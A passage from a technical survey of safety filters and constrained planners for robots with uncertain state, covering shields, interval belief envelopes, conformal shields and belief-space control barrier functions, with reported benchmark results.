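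Replanning with the ordinary limit at every step is only a partial substitute. In a larger tunnel problem, it cut the violation rate from 50% to 31%, while ARCS had no violations. But ARCS is slower on large problems and may never finish. On a rock-sampling task with the cost limit set too high to restrict its choices, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 in 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for an unconstrained solver.

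### A separate filter or a constrained planner

The main argument for a constrained planner is that it can account for the risk limit while planning. At the crossing, a planner given a 2% limit will plan to get three "clear" readings before going, instead of proposing to go after two. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, argue that a shield outside the planner leads to worse plans because the planner's estimates include actions that the shield will block.

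They also criticise solvers based on Lagrange multipliers because these guarantee the limit only once the search has converged, and a robot has to act before then. Their alternative deletes unsafe actions from the search tree as it grows and removes those actions' contributions from the value estimates. The tree contains only actions that meet the limit, so the robot can stop the search at any time and use the best action found so far.

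The main reason to use a separate filter is speed. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* points out that a single tree search must use the same time step for reacting and planning. Short steps let a robot react quickly but prevent it from planning far ahead, while long steps do the reverse. A separate filter can run many times between measurements while a slower controller gathers information, and the paper reports better safety and task success than with constrained solvers. However, these filters need equations of motion that are linear in the control input, and Zhitnikov and Indelman note that it is unclear how to enforce the constraint without such equations.

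A filter also protects the system while the policy is still learning. Wachi and colleagues found that methods with cumulative limits usually guarantee safety only after training has converged, whereas methods with a limit at every step are typically designed to keep the system safe during training too.

Engineers can combine a planner that accounts for the risk limit with a filter that enforces it, as long as both use the same safety requirement.

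## Filters for finite models: allowed actions from possible states and probabilities

A shield is a safety filter for a model with finitely many states. At each step, it allows the policy some actions and blocks the rest. If violations must never happen, the shield needs only the belief support, which is the set of states the system could be in. If some risk is acceptable, the shield also needs probabilities, and engineers often have only estimates of those.

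### Winning regions

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* enforces a *reach-avoid* requirement, which means the system must reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. A belief support is *winning* if some policy can meet this requirement from it. A *winning region* is a set of winning supports, and the shield allows an action only if every support that could come next is in the region.

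*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid. Each move takes it one square, or two if it slips. The robot is in square 2 or 3 of a row, and there is an obstacle in square 5. A move east could put it in square 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks the move. The chance of a slip is 20%, but the shield would block the move even if the chance were one in a million.

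Neither half of the requirement depends on how large the nonzero probabilities are. The system avoids bad states with probability 1 only if no possible sequence of events, however unlikely, leads to one. If the system always has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, a policy that keeps trying will eventually reach it, and a smaller chance only means a longer wait. So if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is.

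At the crossing, the support always contains both states. Going could always cause a collision, and waiting never gets the robot across, so the support isn't winning. Suppose we add a green lamp that can light only when the way is clear. When it lights, the support shrinks to "clear" and the robot can safely go. The support with both states then becomes winning too, because the robot can keep looking until the lamp lights. This holds whether the lamp lights in half of the clear steps or in one out of a thousand.

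Engineers therefore need a list of the possible transitions and readings, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the list can include transitions that never happen. If the system also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact. For example, if a lamp never lights, a shield built for a working lamp would let the robot keep looking forever. Even with an exact list, the shield can't make the policy head for the goal, and the proof that the system reaches it assumes that the policy keeps trying every allowed action.

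### Computing the region in advance

Engineers compute the winning region before the system runs. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) first treats each support as a state in a finite, fully observed decision problem. Standard software can solve that problem, but the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states in the original model. Deciding whether a single support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some models.

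Their faster method works backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the supports that contain only goal states.
2. Search for a simple policy that gets from other supports into the current region without any chance of entering a bad state. The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions.
3. Add the supports from which that policy works, and treat them as shortcuts to the goal in the next search.
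4. Repeat until the search finds nothing new.

Each policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, which keeps the search fast. The shortcuts combine many of these simple policies into a complex one. The method can miss some winning supports, but a shield can still use the incomplete region safely because every support in it has a policy that works. The shield blocks more actions than it has to. Junges and his co-authors report that the method scales to models with billions of supports.

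### Shields inside a planner

A shield can also restrict a planner's search. Sheng and her co-authors add one to POMCP, a tree-search planner that simulates possible futures from particles. They test two versions. *Prior pruning* removes blocked actions only from the first step of the search. *On-the-fly backtracking* also removes them from later steps whenever a simulated future leaves the winning region.

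In tests on three kinds of grid task, the planner without a shield entered unsafe states on every model, while the shielded planners never did. Backtracking usually earned more reward. On a refuelling task with 470 states, it averaged 905 over ten runs, compared with −262 for prior pruning and 742 with no shield. Prior pruning's value estimates still include futures that the shield would later block, which is the same drawback that Zhitnikov and Indelman find in filters outside the planner.

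The guarantee also depends on the particles. Sheng and colleagues check the set of states that have a particle. They acknowledge that this set may omit an unsafe state, as can happen with 100 particles at the crossing. A shield can avoid this error by tracking the support separately, using the update that needs no probabilities.

### Splitting a large model

Dividing the model into parts and solving each part separately can reduce the computation. For a robot in a building with four rooms, Sheng and colleagues start with the room that contains the goal. They compute its winning region, then use the winning squares just inside its doorways as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and continue outwards. The final region is the union of the rooms' regions. This *factored* method handled a model with 1.2 million states, while the whole-model method failed to finish within an hour on one with 37,000.

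The factored region can be smaller than the region for the whole building. In one example, the only safe route from a square goes back into the previous room and then re-enters the current room at a different point. The whole-building calculation finds this route, but the separate calculations miss it because neither room has a guaranteed way to its local goal.

Carr and colleagues compute a separate shield for each part of the state space. Each part includes the states just outside its border, treated as places where the system stops. While the system runs, each shield receives the possible states that lie in its part, and the policy may take only actions that every shield allows. They prove that the system never enters a bad state if the parts together cover every state and every possible starting state. They also give a procedure for reaching the goal, but the proof doesn't cover it.

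Combining the shields in this way can leave no allowed action. This happens, for example, if the robot might be in either of two rooms and one shield allows only a move east while the other allows only a move west.

On a grid task with 257 states, the split reduced computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. It also produced shields for models on which the central method ran out of time. Carr and colleagues describe the gain in model size as two orders of magnitude, but among the models whose full size they report, it is about fivefold, from 10,368 states to 49,235. They chose every split by hand, usually by dividing the grid into quadrants, and leave automatic splitting to future work.

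### Allowing an action by its probability

A support-based shield treats a state with probability 0.49 and one with probability 0.0001 in the same way. To accept a small risk, the shield has to add up probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield for a controller that can see the state. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions this shield allows in state s. The score of action a under belief b is the total probability of the states where the action is allowed:

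φₐ(b) = Σ b(s) over all s with a ∈ Ω(s)

The filter allows the action if the score is at least a threshold β. At the crossing, Ω allows looking and waiting in both states, and going only when the way is clear. The score for going is therefore p, and a 2% risk limit corresponds to β = 0.98.

This rule has a weakness similar to QMDP's. The sets Ω(s) are computed as if the controller will see the state from now on, so an action can pass the test and still lead to a belief from which no action passes. For example, an aircraft near the left edge of a taxiway has to steer right, and one near the right edge has to steer left. If the belief gives each position a probability of 50%, each action has only a 50% probability of being allowed, and the filter blocks both. A winning region excludes such a belief in advance if steering either way could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

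When no action passes the filter, a designer can let the filter relax its threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which deals with fully observed systems, compares each action with the safest one available and allows those that come close enough. At least one action always passes, but even the safest action may be dangerous. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that this relative rule rules out any guarantee for a whole run. With a fixed limit of λ on the risk of each allowed action, they prove that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, assuming that the controller sees the state and always has an allowed action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a fixed limit and, when no action meets it, allows those closest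 to the safest. Its shield also does not account for risk taken earlier in the run.

Tracking past risk doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Whether an action fits within the limit depends partly on what the policy would have done if random outcomes had been different, which the shield never observes. An *optimistic* shield assumes the safest behaviour in those other cases and allows proposed actions until the risk exceeds the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and overrides the policy until the policy has shown enough safe behaviour.

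### When sensor accuracy is only an estimate

The score φₐ(b) depends on the sensor model. If the sensor is a neural network reading camera images, engineers usually estimate its error rates from labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition model is exact and replace each estimated error rate with a range.

For each true state, they count how often the network produced each output and calculate a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a confidence interval that is valid for any sample size. For example, if a sensor correctly identifies a blocked crossing in 170 of 200 labelled readings, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 79% to 90%. The guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true values. A model with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, splitting the 5% chance of error equally allows each interval about a 0.02% chance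 of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider.

With ranges in the sensor model, the same history can lead to many beliefs. The exact set of these beliefs is too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal store only a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability. The resulting set, called the *envelope*, contains every possible belief and usually some impossible ones. The filter updates it with *linear programs*, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints:

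1. **Predict.** Apply the transition model to every belief in the envelope. This step is already linear.
2. **Multiply.** For each state, the new unnormalised probability is u = yw, where y is the predicted probability and w is the likelihood of the reading. Both are uncertain, so the product isn't linear. The filter replaces it with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. For example, if y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, which gives u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻.
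3. **Normalise.** Dividing by the sum of the u values isn't linear either. The filter instead scales all the variables by a common factor and requires the scaled u values to add up to a constant.
4. **Find the new limits.** Solve one linear program for the lowest probability of each state and one for the highest.

To check an action, the filter solves one more linear program to find the action's lowest score across all beliefs in the envelope. The filter allows the action only if that score is at least β.

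Suppose the sensor at the crossing is known only to be between 80% and 90% accurate. The table shows the probability of a blockage after a run of "clear" readings.

| "Clear" readings | If accuracy is 90% | If accuracy is 85% | If accuracy is 80% (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 13.8% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

A filter that uses the single estimate of 85% and a 2% limit lets the robot go after three "clear" readings. The envelope filter uses the worst case of 2.8%, so it blocks the robot until the fourth reading. In the worst case, further readings never bring the probability below 1.7%, so under a 1.5% limit this filter would never let the robot go.

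The envelope also allows the sensor's accuracy to change from one reading to the next. If the robot reads "blocked" and then "clear", the worst case is an accuracy of 90% for the first reading and 80% for the second, which puts the danger at 51%. With the same accuracy for both readings, anywhere between 80% and 90%, the danger is at most 39%. The filter is therefore more cautious than necessary when the accuracy is unknown but constant.

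### What the guarantee covers

Let C be a set of safe states, and suppose that any action in Ω(s), taken from a state in C, keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. An action that passes the filter is in Ω(s) with probability at least β. Each step therefore keeps the system safe with probability at least βγ, and H steps do so with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This holds if the intervals contain the true error rates, which has probability at least λ over the random choice of labelled data. In full, the guarantee is

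Pr[ Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ

The outer probability refers to the data and the inner one to the run. An unlucky data set can make the inner bound false for every run with the same filter.

The bound falls quickly as H grows. In the paper's tests γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed probability of safety is 36% over 20 steps and 28% over 25. Guaranteeing 90% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.995. The actual probability of safety can be much higher than the bound. At the crossing, where the robot takes only one risky action, a β of 0.98 guarantees 67% over 20 steps, but the chance of avoiding a collision is at least 98%.

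*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the reverse case, where the controller sees the state but has to learn the transition probabilities from samples. It too builds a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence. A robot whose sensor and motion are both uncertain would need both methods, which neither paper combines.

### Tests on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their filter on four simulated tasks.

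| Task | Safety requirement | States | Observations | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | keep an aircraft near the taxiway centreline, using a camera | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | cross a grid without hitting an obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | keep a pole balanced on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | cross a grid without a collision or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

They compared five shields, using the same trained policy for each:

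- The **envelope** shield works as described above.
- The **single-belief** shield tracks one belief, using the estimated error rates as if they were exact.
- The **sampled** shield tracks 500 beliefs drawn from the possible ones. It can miss the worst belief, so it has no guarantee.
- The **latest-reading** shield ignores all earlier readings.
- The **support-based** shield uses a winning region.

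Each run failed, got stuck because the shield blocked every action, or finished safely. The next table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs, with 200 runs per condition. Each run used a sensor model drawn at random from within the intervals. For each shield with a threshold, the researchers tried nine values of β and reported the one with the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: fail / stuck | Obstacle: fail / stuck | CartPole: fail / stuck | Refuel: fail / stuck |
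|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

A low failure rate is hard to interpret without the stuck rate, because a run that stops early has less time to fail. On TaxiNet, the support-based shield failed in only 9% of runs, but no run finished safely. The shield's winning region was empty because every reachable support contained states that needed conflicting actions. On Obstacle, the envelope shield failed about a third as often as the single-belief shield, but only 14% of its runs finished safely, compared with 31.5%.

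The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than the table suggests. Its 25.5% failure rate came from β = 0.90. At β = 0.95 it failed in 34% of runs, almost the same as the single-belief shield's 35.5%, and got stuck more often. Picking the best of nine noisy results also tends to make a shield look better than it is. When the researchers searched for a fixed sensor model that caused as many failures as possible, the envelope had a clear lead at β = 0.95, failing in 27% of runs against the single belief's 37.5%. The gap was smaller in a separate test that varied the interval width, again with a harmful sensor model. There, the best results at β = 0.90 were 27% failures for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief, but the envelope got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single belief in 0.5%.

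When β is chosen to maximize the number of runs finished safely, the single-belief shield does better than the envelope on both tasks where the envelope can run. It safely finished 63% of TaxiNet runs, against 53% for the envelope, and 42% of Obstacle runs, against 31%. The envelope suits a system that can stop safely and call for help, because getting stuck is then much less serious than failing.

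None of the shields made TaxiNet safe by ordinary standards. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining failures to the task itself, because one noisy reading leaves several positions plausible and a filter can't recover information the sensor didn't supply. The envelope also adds some caution. On TaxiNet, its worst-case score for an action was on average about 0.05 lower than the lowest score found by sampling beliefs under the same assumptions. With a threshold of 0.95, a difference of that size can determine whether the filter allows an action.

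CartPole has as many observations as states, and each reading nearly identifies the state, so every shield that could run did about equally well. Refuel is harder because the researchers removed the readings that directly showed whether the robot had crashed or run out of fuel. The linear programs were too slow for Refuel's 344 states, and there were too many possible supports for the support-based method. The remaining shields could eliminate failures only by getting stuck in at least 84% of runs, and those with memory obstructed the policy more than they protected it. But with a threshold of 0.50, the latest-reading shield, which has no memory, finished 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%.

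Computing time limits the use of the envelope even on small models. One check on TaxiNet took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for the sampled shield and about 0.009 for the single belief. A machine that acts ten times a second could barely use the envelope on a model with 16 states.

### Conformal shields

Instead of modelling the sensor's errors state by state, Scarbro and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to turn a network's single estimate of the state into a set of possible states. They run the network on labelled images that it didn't see in training and use its errors to decide how large the sets must be. The set for a new image then contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

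The method needs neither a belief nor an observation model, but it uses only the latest reading. A single reading of the crossing is correct 85% of the time, so a set containing only the state it indicates would fall short of 95% coverage. A standard conformal method would include both states, and the shield would stop the robot from going, no matter how many "clear" readings it had received.

The coverage guarantee also assumes that the labelled images and the later ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations. The shield can break this assumption because it changes the policy's actions and therefore which states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the procedure, but they leave proofs of safety for individual actions and whole runs to future work. Intervals for each state's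 error rates stay valid however often the system visits that state, but they too fail if the error rates change.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on TaxiNet with a different, simulated set of camera data.

| Shield and setting | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
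| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At high coverage, the conformal shield prevented failures mainly by stopping almost every run. At 95% coverage it never got stuck, but three-quarters of the runs failed. The test didn't include changes in the mix of situations, where the interval method should have its main advantage.

All these shields need a finite model, and dividing a continuous system into cells adds an error that their guarantees don't cover. For CartPole, Scarbro and Mangal divided position, velocity, pole angle and angular velocity into three ranges each, which gives 81 cells, plus one failure state. Their theorem applies to that model, and extending it to the real cart would require a separate bound on how far the cart's motion can differ from the model's.

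## Filters for continuous motion: barrier functions on the belief

A shield needs a finite list of states, but a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. A *barrier function* keeps such a system safe without dividing its motion into cells. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. The standard theory assumes the state is known. Since 2023, a group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has done much of the work to extend it to beliefs.

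### The barrier condition for a known state

Suppose a vehicle on a straight track must not pass a wall at 10 metres, and the controller sets its speed, u. A natural barrier function is the remaining distance, h = 10 − x. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −h

Driving forwards reduces h at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. The speed limit is 2.5 metres per second at 7.5 metres, 1 at 9 metres and zero at the wall. The vehicle can keep approaching the wall but never crosses it. If it started beyond the wall, h would be negative and the condition would make it reverse.

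More generally, let the state follow ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f gives the motion without any control and g gives the effect of the control. The condition becomes

(∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −h(x)

For any given state, this is a linear inequality in u. The filter can therefore find the permitted control closest to the proposed one, u₀, by solving a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

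minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the barrier condition

Suppose a robot is 1 metre from the wall, and its policy proposes moving at 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 metres per second along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

In many vehicles, u sets the acceleration instead of the speed, so it doesn't appear in dh/dt. The filter has to constrain the second derivative as well, for example with d²h/dt² + 2 dh/dt + h ≥ 0. At 7.5 metres and 2 metres per second, this requires the vehicle to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. If its brakes are too weak for that, no control meets the condition, and h is not a valid barrier function for this vehicle. Designers have to choose h so that a permitted control exists in every safe state, which is difficult for complicated machines.

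### A barrier on a Gaussian belief

When the state is uncertain, the filter can apply the same condition to the belief. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, do this for the Gaussian beliefs of an extended Kalman filter. With a 1% risk limit at each moment, the vehicle on the track must keep its mean position plus 2.33 standard deviations at or below 10. The barrier function on the belief is therefore

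h_b = 10 − m − 2.33s

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. For a flat boundary in several dimensions, αᵀx ≥ β, it becomes αᵀm − β − 2.33√(αᵀPα), where P is the covariance matrix.

A belief with mean 7.5 and variance 1 passes, because 7.5 + 2.33 = 9.83. But the filter also has to allow for how the belief changes between readings. The mean moves with the vehicle and the variance grows, both predictably, so the ordinary barrier condition applies to h_b. If motion noise adds 0.25 to the variance every second, s grows at 0.125 metres per second, which reduces the margin by 0.29 metres per second. The margin is only 0.17 metres, so the condition requires u ≤ 0.17 − 0.29 = −0.12, and the vehicle has to back away slowly until the next reading. With a known position of 7.5, it could have driven forwards at up to 2.5 metres per second.

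A Gaussian belief over a quadrotor's 12 state variables has 90 parameters. The quadratic program stays small, however, because it still chooses only the quadrotor's four controls. Vahs and colleagues report control rates of up to 1,000 Hz.

### When a reading moves the belief

A new reading changes the belief instantly. Suppose the vehicle's belief has mean 7.5 and variance 1, and its sensor has an error variance of 0.25. After a reading of 9.4, the Kalman update moves the mean to 9.02 and cuts the variance to 0.2. The belief now fails the safety test, because 9.02 + 2.33 × 0.447 = 10.06. The vehicle hasn't moved, and no control could have prevented the jump.

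The probability that the vehicle is past the wall was 0.6% before the reading and is 1.4% after it. Averaged over all possible readings, the updated probability would still be 0.6%, so this reading only means that this run is one of the riskier ones. Under the model, about 5% of readings from this belief would push the probability over the limit.

Vahs and colleagues derive a bound on this probability. It is highest when the belief is at the limit before the reading, and it depends only on the sensor and the predicted variance. In their example, with a predicted variance of 0.3 and a sensor variance of 0.1, it is 9%. After such a jump, the barrier condition drives the belief back towards the safe set, but the risk stays above the limit until the belief gets there.

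Their remedy is to keep an extra margin. To hold the chance of a bad jump to 1%, the vehicle on the track needs an h_b of at least 0.79, instead of 0, before the reading. With a variance of 1, the mean can then be at most 6.88 metres, compared with 7.67 without the margin.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using a 1% risk limit and 100 runs. The robot collided once without the extra margin and never with it. With a planner that optimised 40 steps ahead, it collided three times, because the optimisation problem sometimes had no solution and the researchers had to relax the safety constraint. These differences in collisions are small enough to be chance, but the planner was clearly slower to compute, taking 350 milliseconds per step compared with less than 2 for the filter. The planner did reach the goal sooner, in 3.4 seconds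 compared with 4.2, because a barrier filter reacts only to the present belief.

A small quadrotor also flew through a U-shaped corridor where the sensor noise and the rate of readings changed between segments. All 20 flights with the belief filter avoided collisions, while a filter that used only the mean position did not keep the drone safe. The drone stopped in front of an obstacle and then moved slowly around its wider side, which took about 5 to 10 seconds. In another test, a person with a gamepad tried to steer the drone out of a box while a fan blew on it. The drone could measure only its speed, so its position became less certain over time, and the filter kept it closer and closer to the middle of the box.

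### From a Gaussian to particles

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it is a poor fit for the belief of a robot that might be in either of two places. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) defines a barrier function directly on the particles of a particle filter. The function uses the conditional value at risk, which here is the average safety margin over the worst part of the belief. Estimates of this average from a finite set of particles tend to be too high, so the safety filter uses a statistical lower bound instead. With 100 particles, the plain estimate was too high in every test run.

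In 100 simulated runs with a two-peaked starting belief, a filter that protected only the mean position had 46 collisions, and one that protected only the most likely particle had 42. The particle barrier had two collisions when it averaged over the worst 20% of the belief and none when it averaged over the worst 5%. A filter that used a large safety ball around the mean also had no collisions, but it kept the robot much further from the obstacle.

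This barrier sets only a per-moment limit, so the risk can still accumulate over time. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* closes this gap for the interval between two readings. Its filter works as follows:

1. **Start.** After a reading, resample the particles. Give each one a *running minimum*, which starts at its current value of h.
2. **Move.** Move each particle with the executed control and its own random noise. Lower its running minimum whenever h falls below it.
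3. **Rank.** Sort the particles by running minimum, with the safest first, and keep the first p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where N is the number of particles and δ is the risk limit for the interval.
4. **Constrain.** Write one barrier condition for each particle kept.
5. **Choose.** Solve a quadratic program for the control closest to the proposed one that meets all p conditions, then go back to step 2 until the next reading.

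With 1,000 particles and a 1% limit, p is 991, so the filter can ignore nine particles. The running minimum determines which nine. A particle that crosses the wall and comes back keeps a negative running minimum, so it still counts as a violation. If the filter ignores one group of particles now and a different group later, both groups count toward the nine.

The ranking step uses conformal prediction. If the true state is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the particles, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it ranks at least as high as the lowest-ranked particle kept is then at least p/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. So if all the particles kept stay safe for the whole interval, the true state does too with probability at least 1 − δ.

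### What the guarantee assumes

This argument holds only if the particles are independent samples from the true belief, the quadratic program always has a solution, and no reading turns a belief that passes into one that fails.

The second is stricter than it looks. Random motion could carry a particle across the wall at any moment, so the paper applies the barrier condition to 1/h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. On the track, with the same motion noise as before, the vehicle must reverse at about 2.5 metres per second when a particle is 10 centimetres from the wall, and at 25 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. Real vehicles have a top speed, so the program has no solution once a particle that the filter must protect gets close enough to the wall.

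The reading of 9.4 broke the third assumption. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* gives an example in which resampling copies unsafe particles until there are more of them than the filter may ignore.

The paper doesn't discuss another difficulty. Conformal prediction treats the true state and the particles alike, but the filter uses the particles to choose its control, so the control may be safer for the particles than for the true state. For example, a robot could move so that a small obstacle passes through a gap in its cloud of particles. This is safe for every particle, but not for the robot if its true position is in the gap. Using more particles leaves fewer and smaller gaps.

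To meet a limit of δ over a mission with M readings, the designer sets the limit for each interval to 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M), as before.

### Learning where to look

A filter can keep a robot safe without helping it reach its goal. If the robot is unsure where it is, the filter may block every route because some of the belief's particles would hit an obstacle on each one. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* therefore uses three controllers. A simple reference controller steers the mean of the belief towards the goal. An information-gathering controller changes that command when the belief is too spread out, and the safety filter then corrects the result.

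The second controller measures how spread out the belief is by the radius of a ball around the mean that contains the true state with, say, 99% probability. It finds this radius with conformal prediction again, and the robot counts as localised when the radius is below a target. Entropy, the usual choice, doesn't work for equally weighted particles because it depends only on their number. For 2,000 particles it is 7.6 whether they are all in one room or scattered across a building.

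Reducing the radius greedily can fail, because a robot may have to cross a large area without useful readings before it finds a landmark. The controller instead uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is positive until the system reaches its target and that a suitable control can always reduce. The researchers learn this function with reinforcement learning. At every step, the agent loses 1 plus an amount that grows with the radius, so the value of a belief reflects how much effort it will take to become localised. The Lyapunov function is the negative of that value. At each reading, the controller picks the action closest to the reference command that reduces the function by a required amount on average.

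The paper proves that the optimal value function has the required property under certain conditions, but a trained network only approximates that function. In a test with two particles and 10,000 starting beliefs, the required decrease was available in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the definition, and every run ended with the robot localised.

### Results in simulation

The researchers compared versions of this system with two constrained tree-search planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, over 100 runs per task. In the Lightdark task, a robot on a line has to reach the middle, but its readings are most accurate at the edge of the unsafe area. In the Antenna task, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna, so its belief can be ring-shaped. In both tasks, the filter's limit was 1% per interval. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout.

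| Controller | Lightdark: reached / safe / success | Antenna: reached / safe / success |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51% / 100% / 51% | 53% / 37% / 33% |
| Reference and filter | 51% / 100% / 51% | 5% / 98% / 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% / 3% / 3% | 97% / 41% / 40% |
| All three | 99% / 100% / 99% | 95% / 98% / 95% |
| CPOMCPOW, 1-second steps | 72% / 69% / 40% | not run |
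| CPOMCPOW, 0.1-second steps | 52% / 86% / 47% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, 1-second steps | 90% / 35% / 35% | not run |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1-second steps | 66% / 79% / 56% | 0% / 99% / 0% |

In the Antenna task, adding the filter to the reference controller raised safety from 37% to 98%, but the robot then reached the goal in only 5% of runs. Adding information gathering as well raised success to 95%. In Lightdark, information gathering without the filter was safe in only 3% of runs, because the robot went to the edge of the unsafe area to take readings and often crossed it.

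In Lightdark, shorter time steps made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal, as expected from the trade-off between reacting quickly and planning far ahead. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, contrary to its own results.)

The comparison probably favours the layered system. The planners maximised a reward based on distance to the goal while limiting an expected cost, but they were scored on a different problem. They also used settings from an earlier paper rather than ones tuned for these tasks. With 100 runs, an observed safety rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 93% to nearly 100%.

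In the third task, Bumper, far more runs were safe than the guarantee required. The robot learns its position only by bumping into walls. With a 1% risk limit per interval, it would never have moved from its starting belief, so the researchers raised the limit to 10%. A run lasts up to 10 seconds with five readings per second, or up to 50 intervals, so the guaranteed probability that a full-length run is safe is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Across all versions tested, 87% to 97% of runs were safe. The bound assumes that the robot takes the full permitted risk in every interval, but it is near an obstacle in only a few.

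The robot took more or less of that permitted risk depending on the controller in front of the filter. The next table shows results for different required decreases in the Lyapunov function at each reading.

| Required decrease | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Path length in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.2 m |
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.1 m |
| 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.2 m |
| 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.1 m |

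A smaller requirement let the robot head for the goal sooner and gather information on the way. Its path was less than half as long, but it travelled with a less certain belief, and about 10% of runs became unsafe under the same filter and limit. At 0.1, the theoretical upper bound on the average number of readings needed to become localised is about 800, but the run ended after 50.

The reference controller and the filter can also work against each other. In one Bumper run, the robot hit the right-hand wall and its belief split into separate clusters. The reference controller kept steering north-east, which would have taken many of the particles through the unsafe area, so the filter held the robot still until time ran out. To detect this, the robot can monitor the Lyapunov function. If the function hasn't fallen for a second, the robot switches to the action that reduces it most. This freed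 the robot in the example, but it isn't guaranteed to work every time.

### A floating robot that finds its way by touch

The same system ran on a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, imitating a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform detected when it hit a wall and received a noisy measurement of its speed. Its belief had 8,000 particles, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, for a total of 32,000 numbers. The filter ran 50 times a second, and the information-gathering controller ran 10 times a second.

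The platform had to reach a repair station beyond a narrow corridor. After 12 seconds it bumped into the top wall, which showed its vertical position accurately enough for it to enter the corridor. At about 41 seconds it bumped into another wall to determine its horizontal position. In a second layout, it started twice from the same belief but in different true positions, and needed one bump in one run and three in the other. The researchers had trained the information-gathering controller only in simulation and used it in both layouts without retraining. They report individual runs but no success rate, so the test shows that the method runs fast enough on real hardware, but not how often it fails.

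### Calibrating the error over whole runs

Multiplying guarantees over many intervals gives a weak overall guarantee, as Bumper shows. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies conformal prediction to whole runs instead. Its filter needs only a single state estimate and a bound on that estimate's error.

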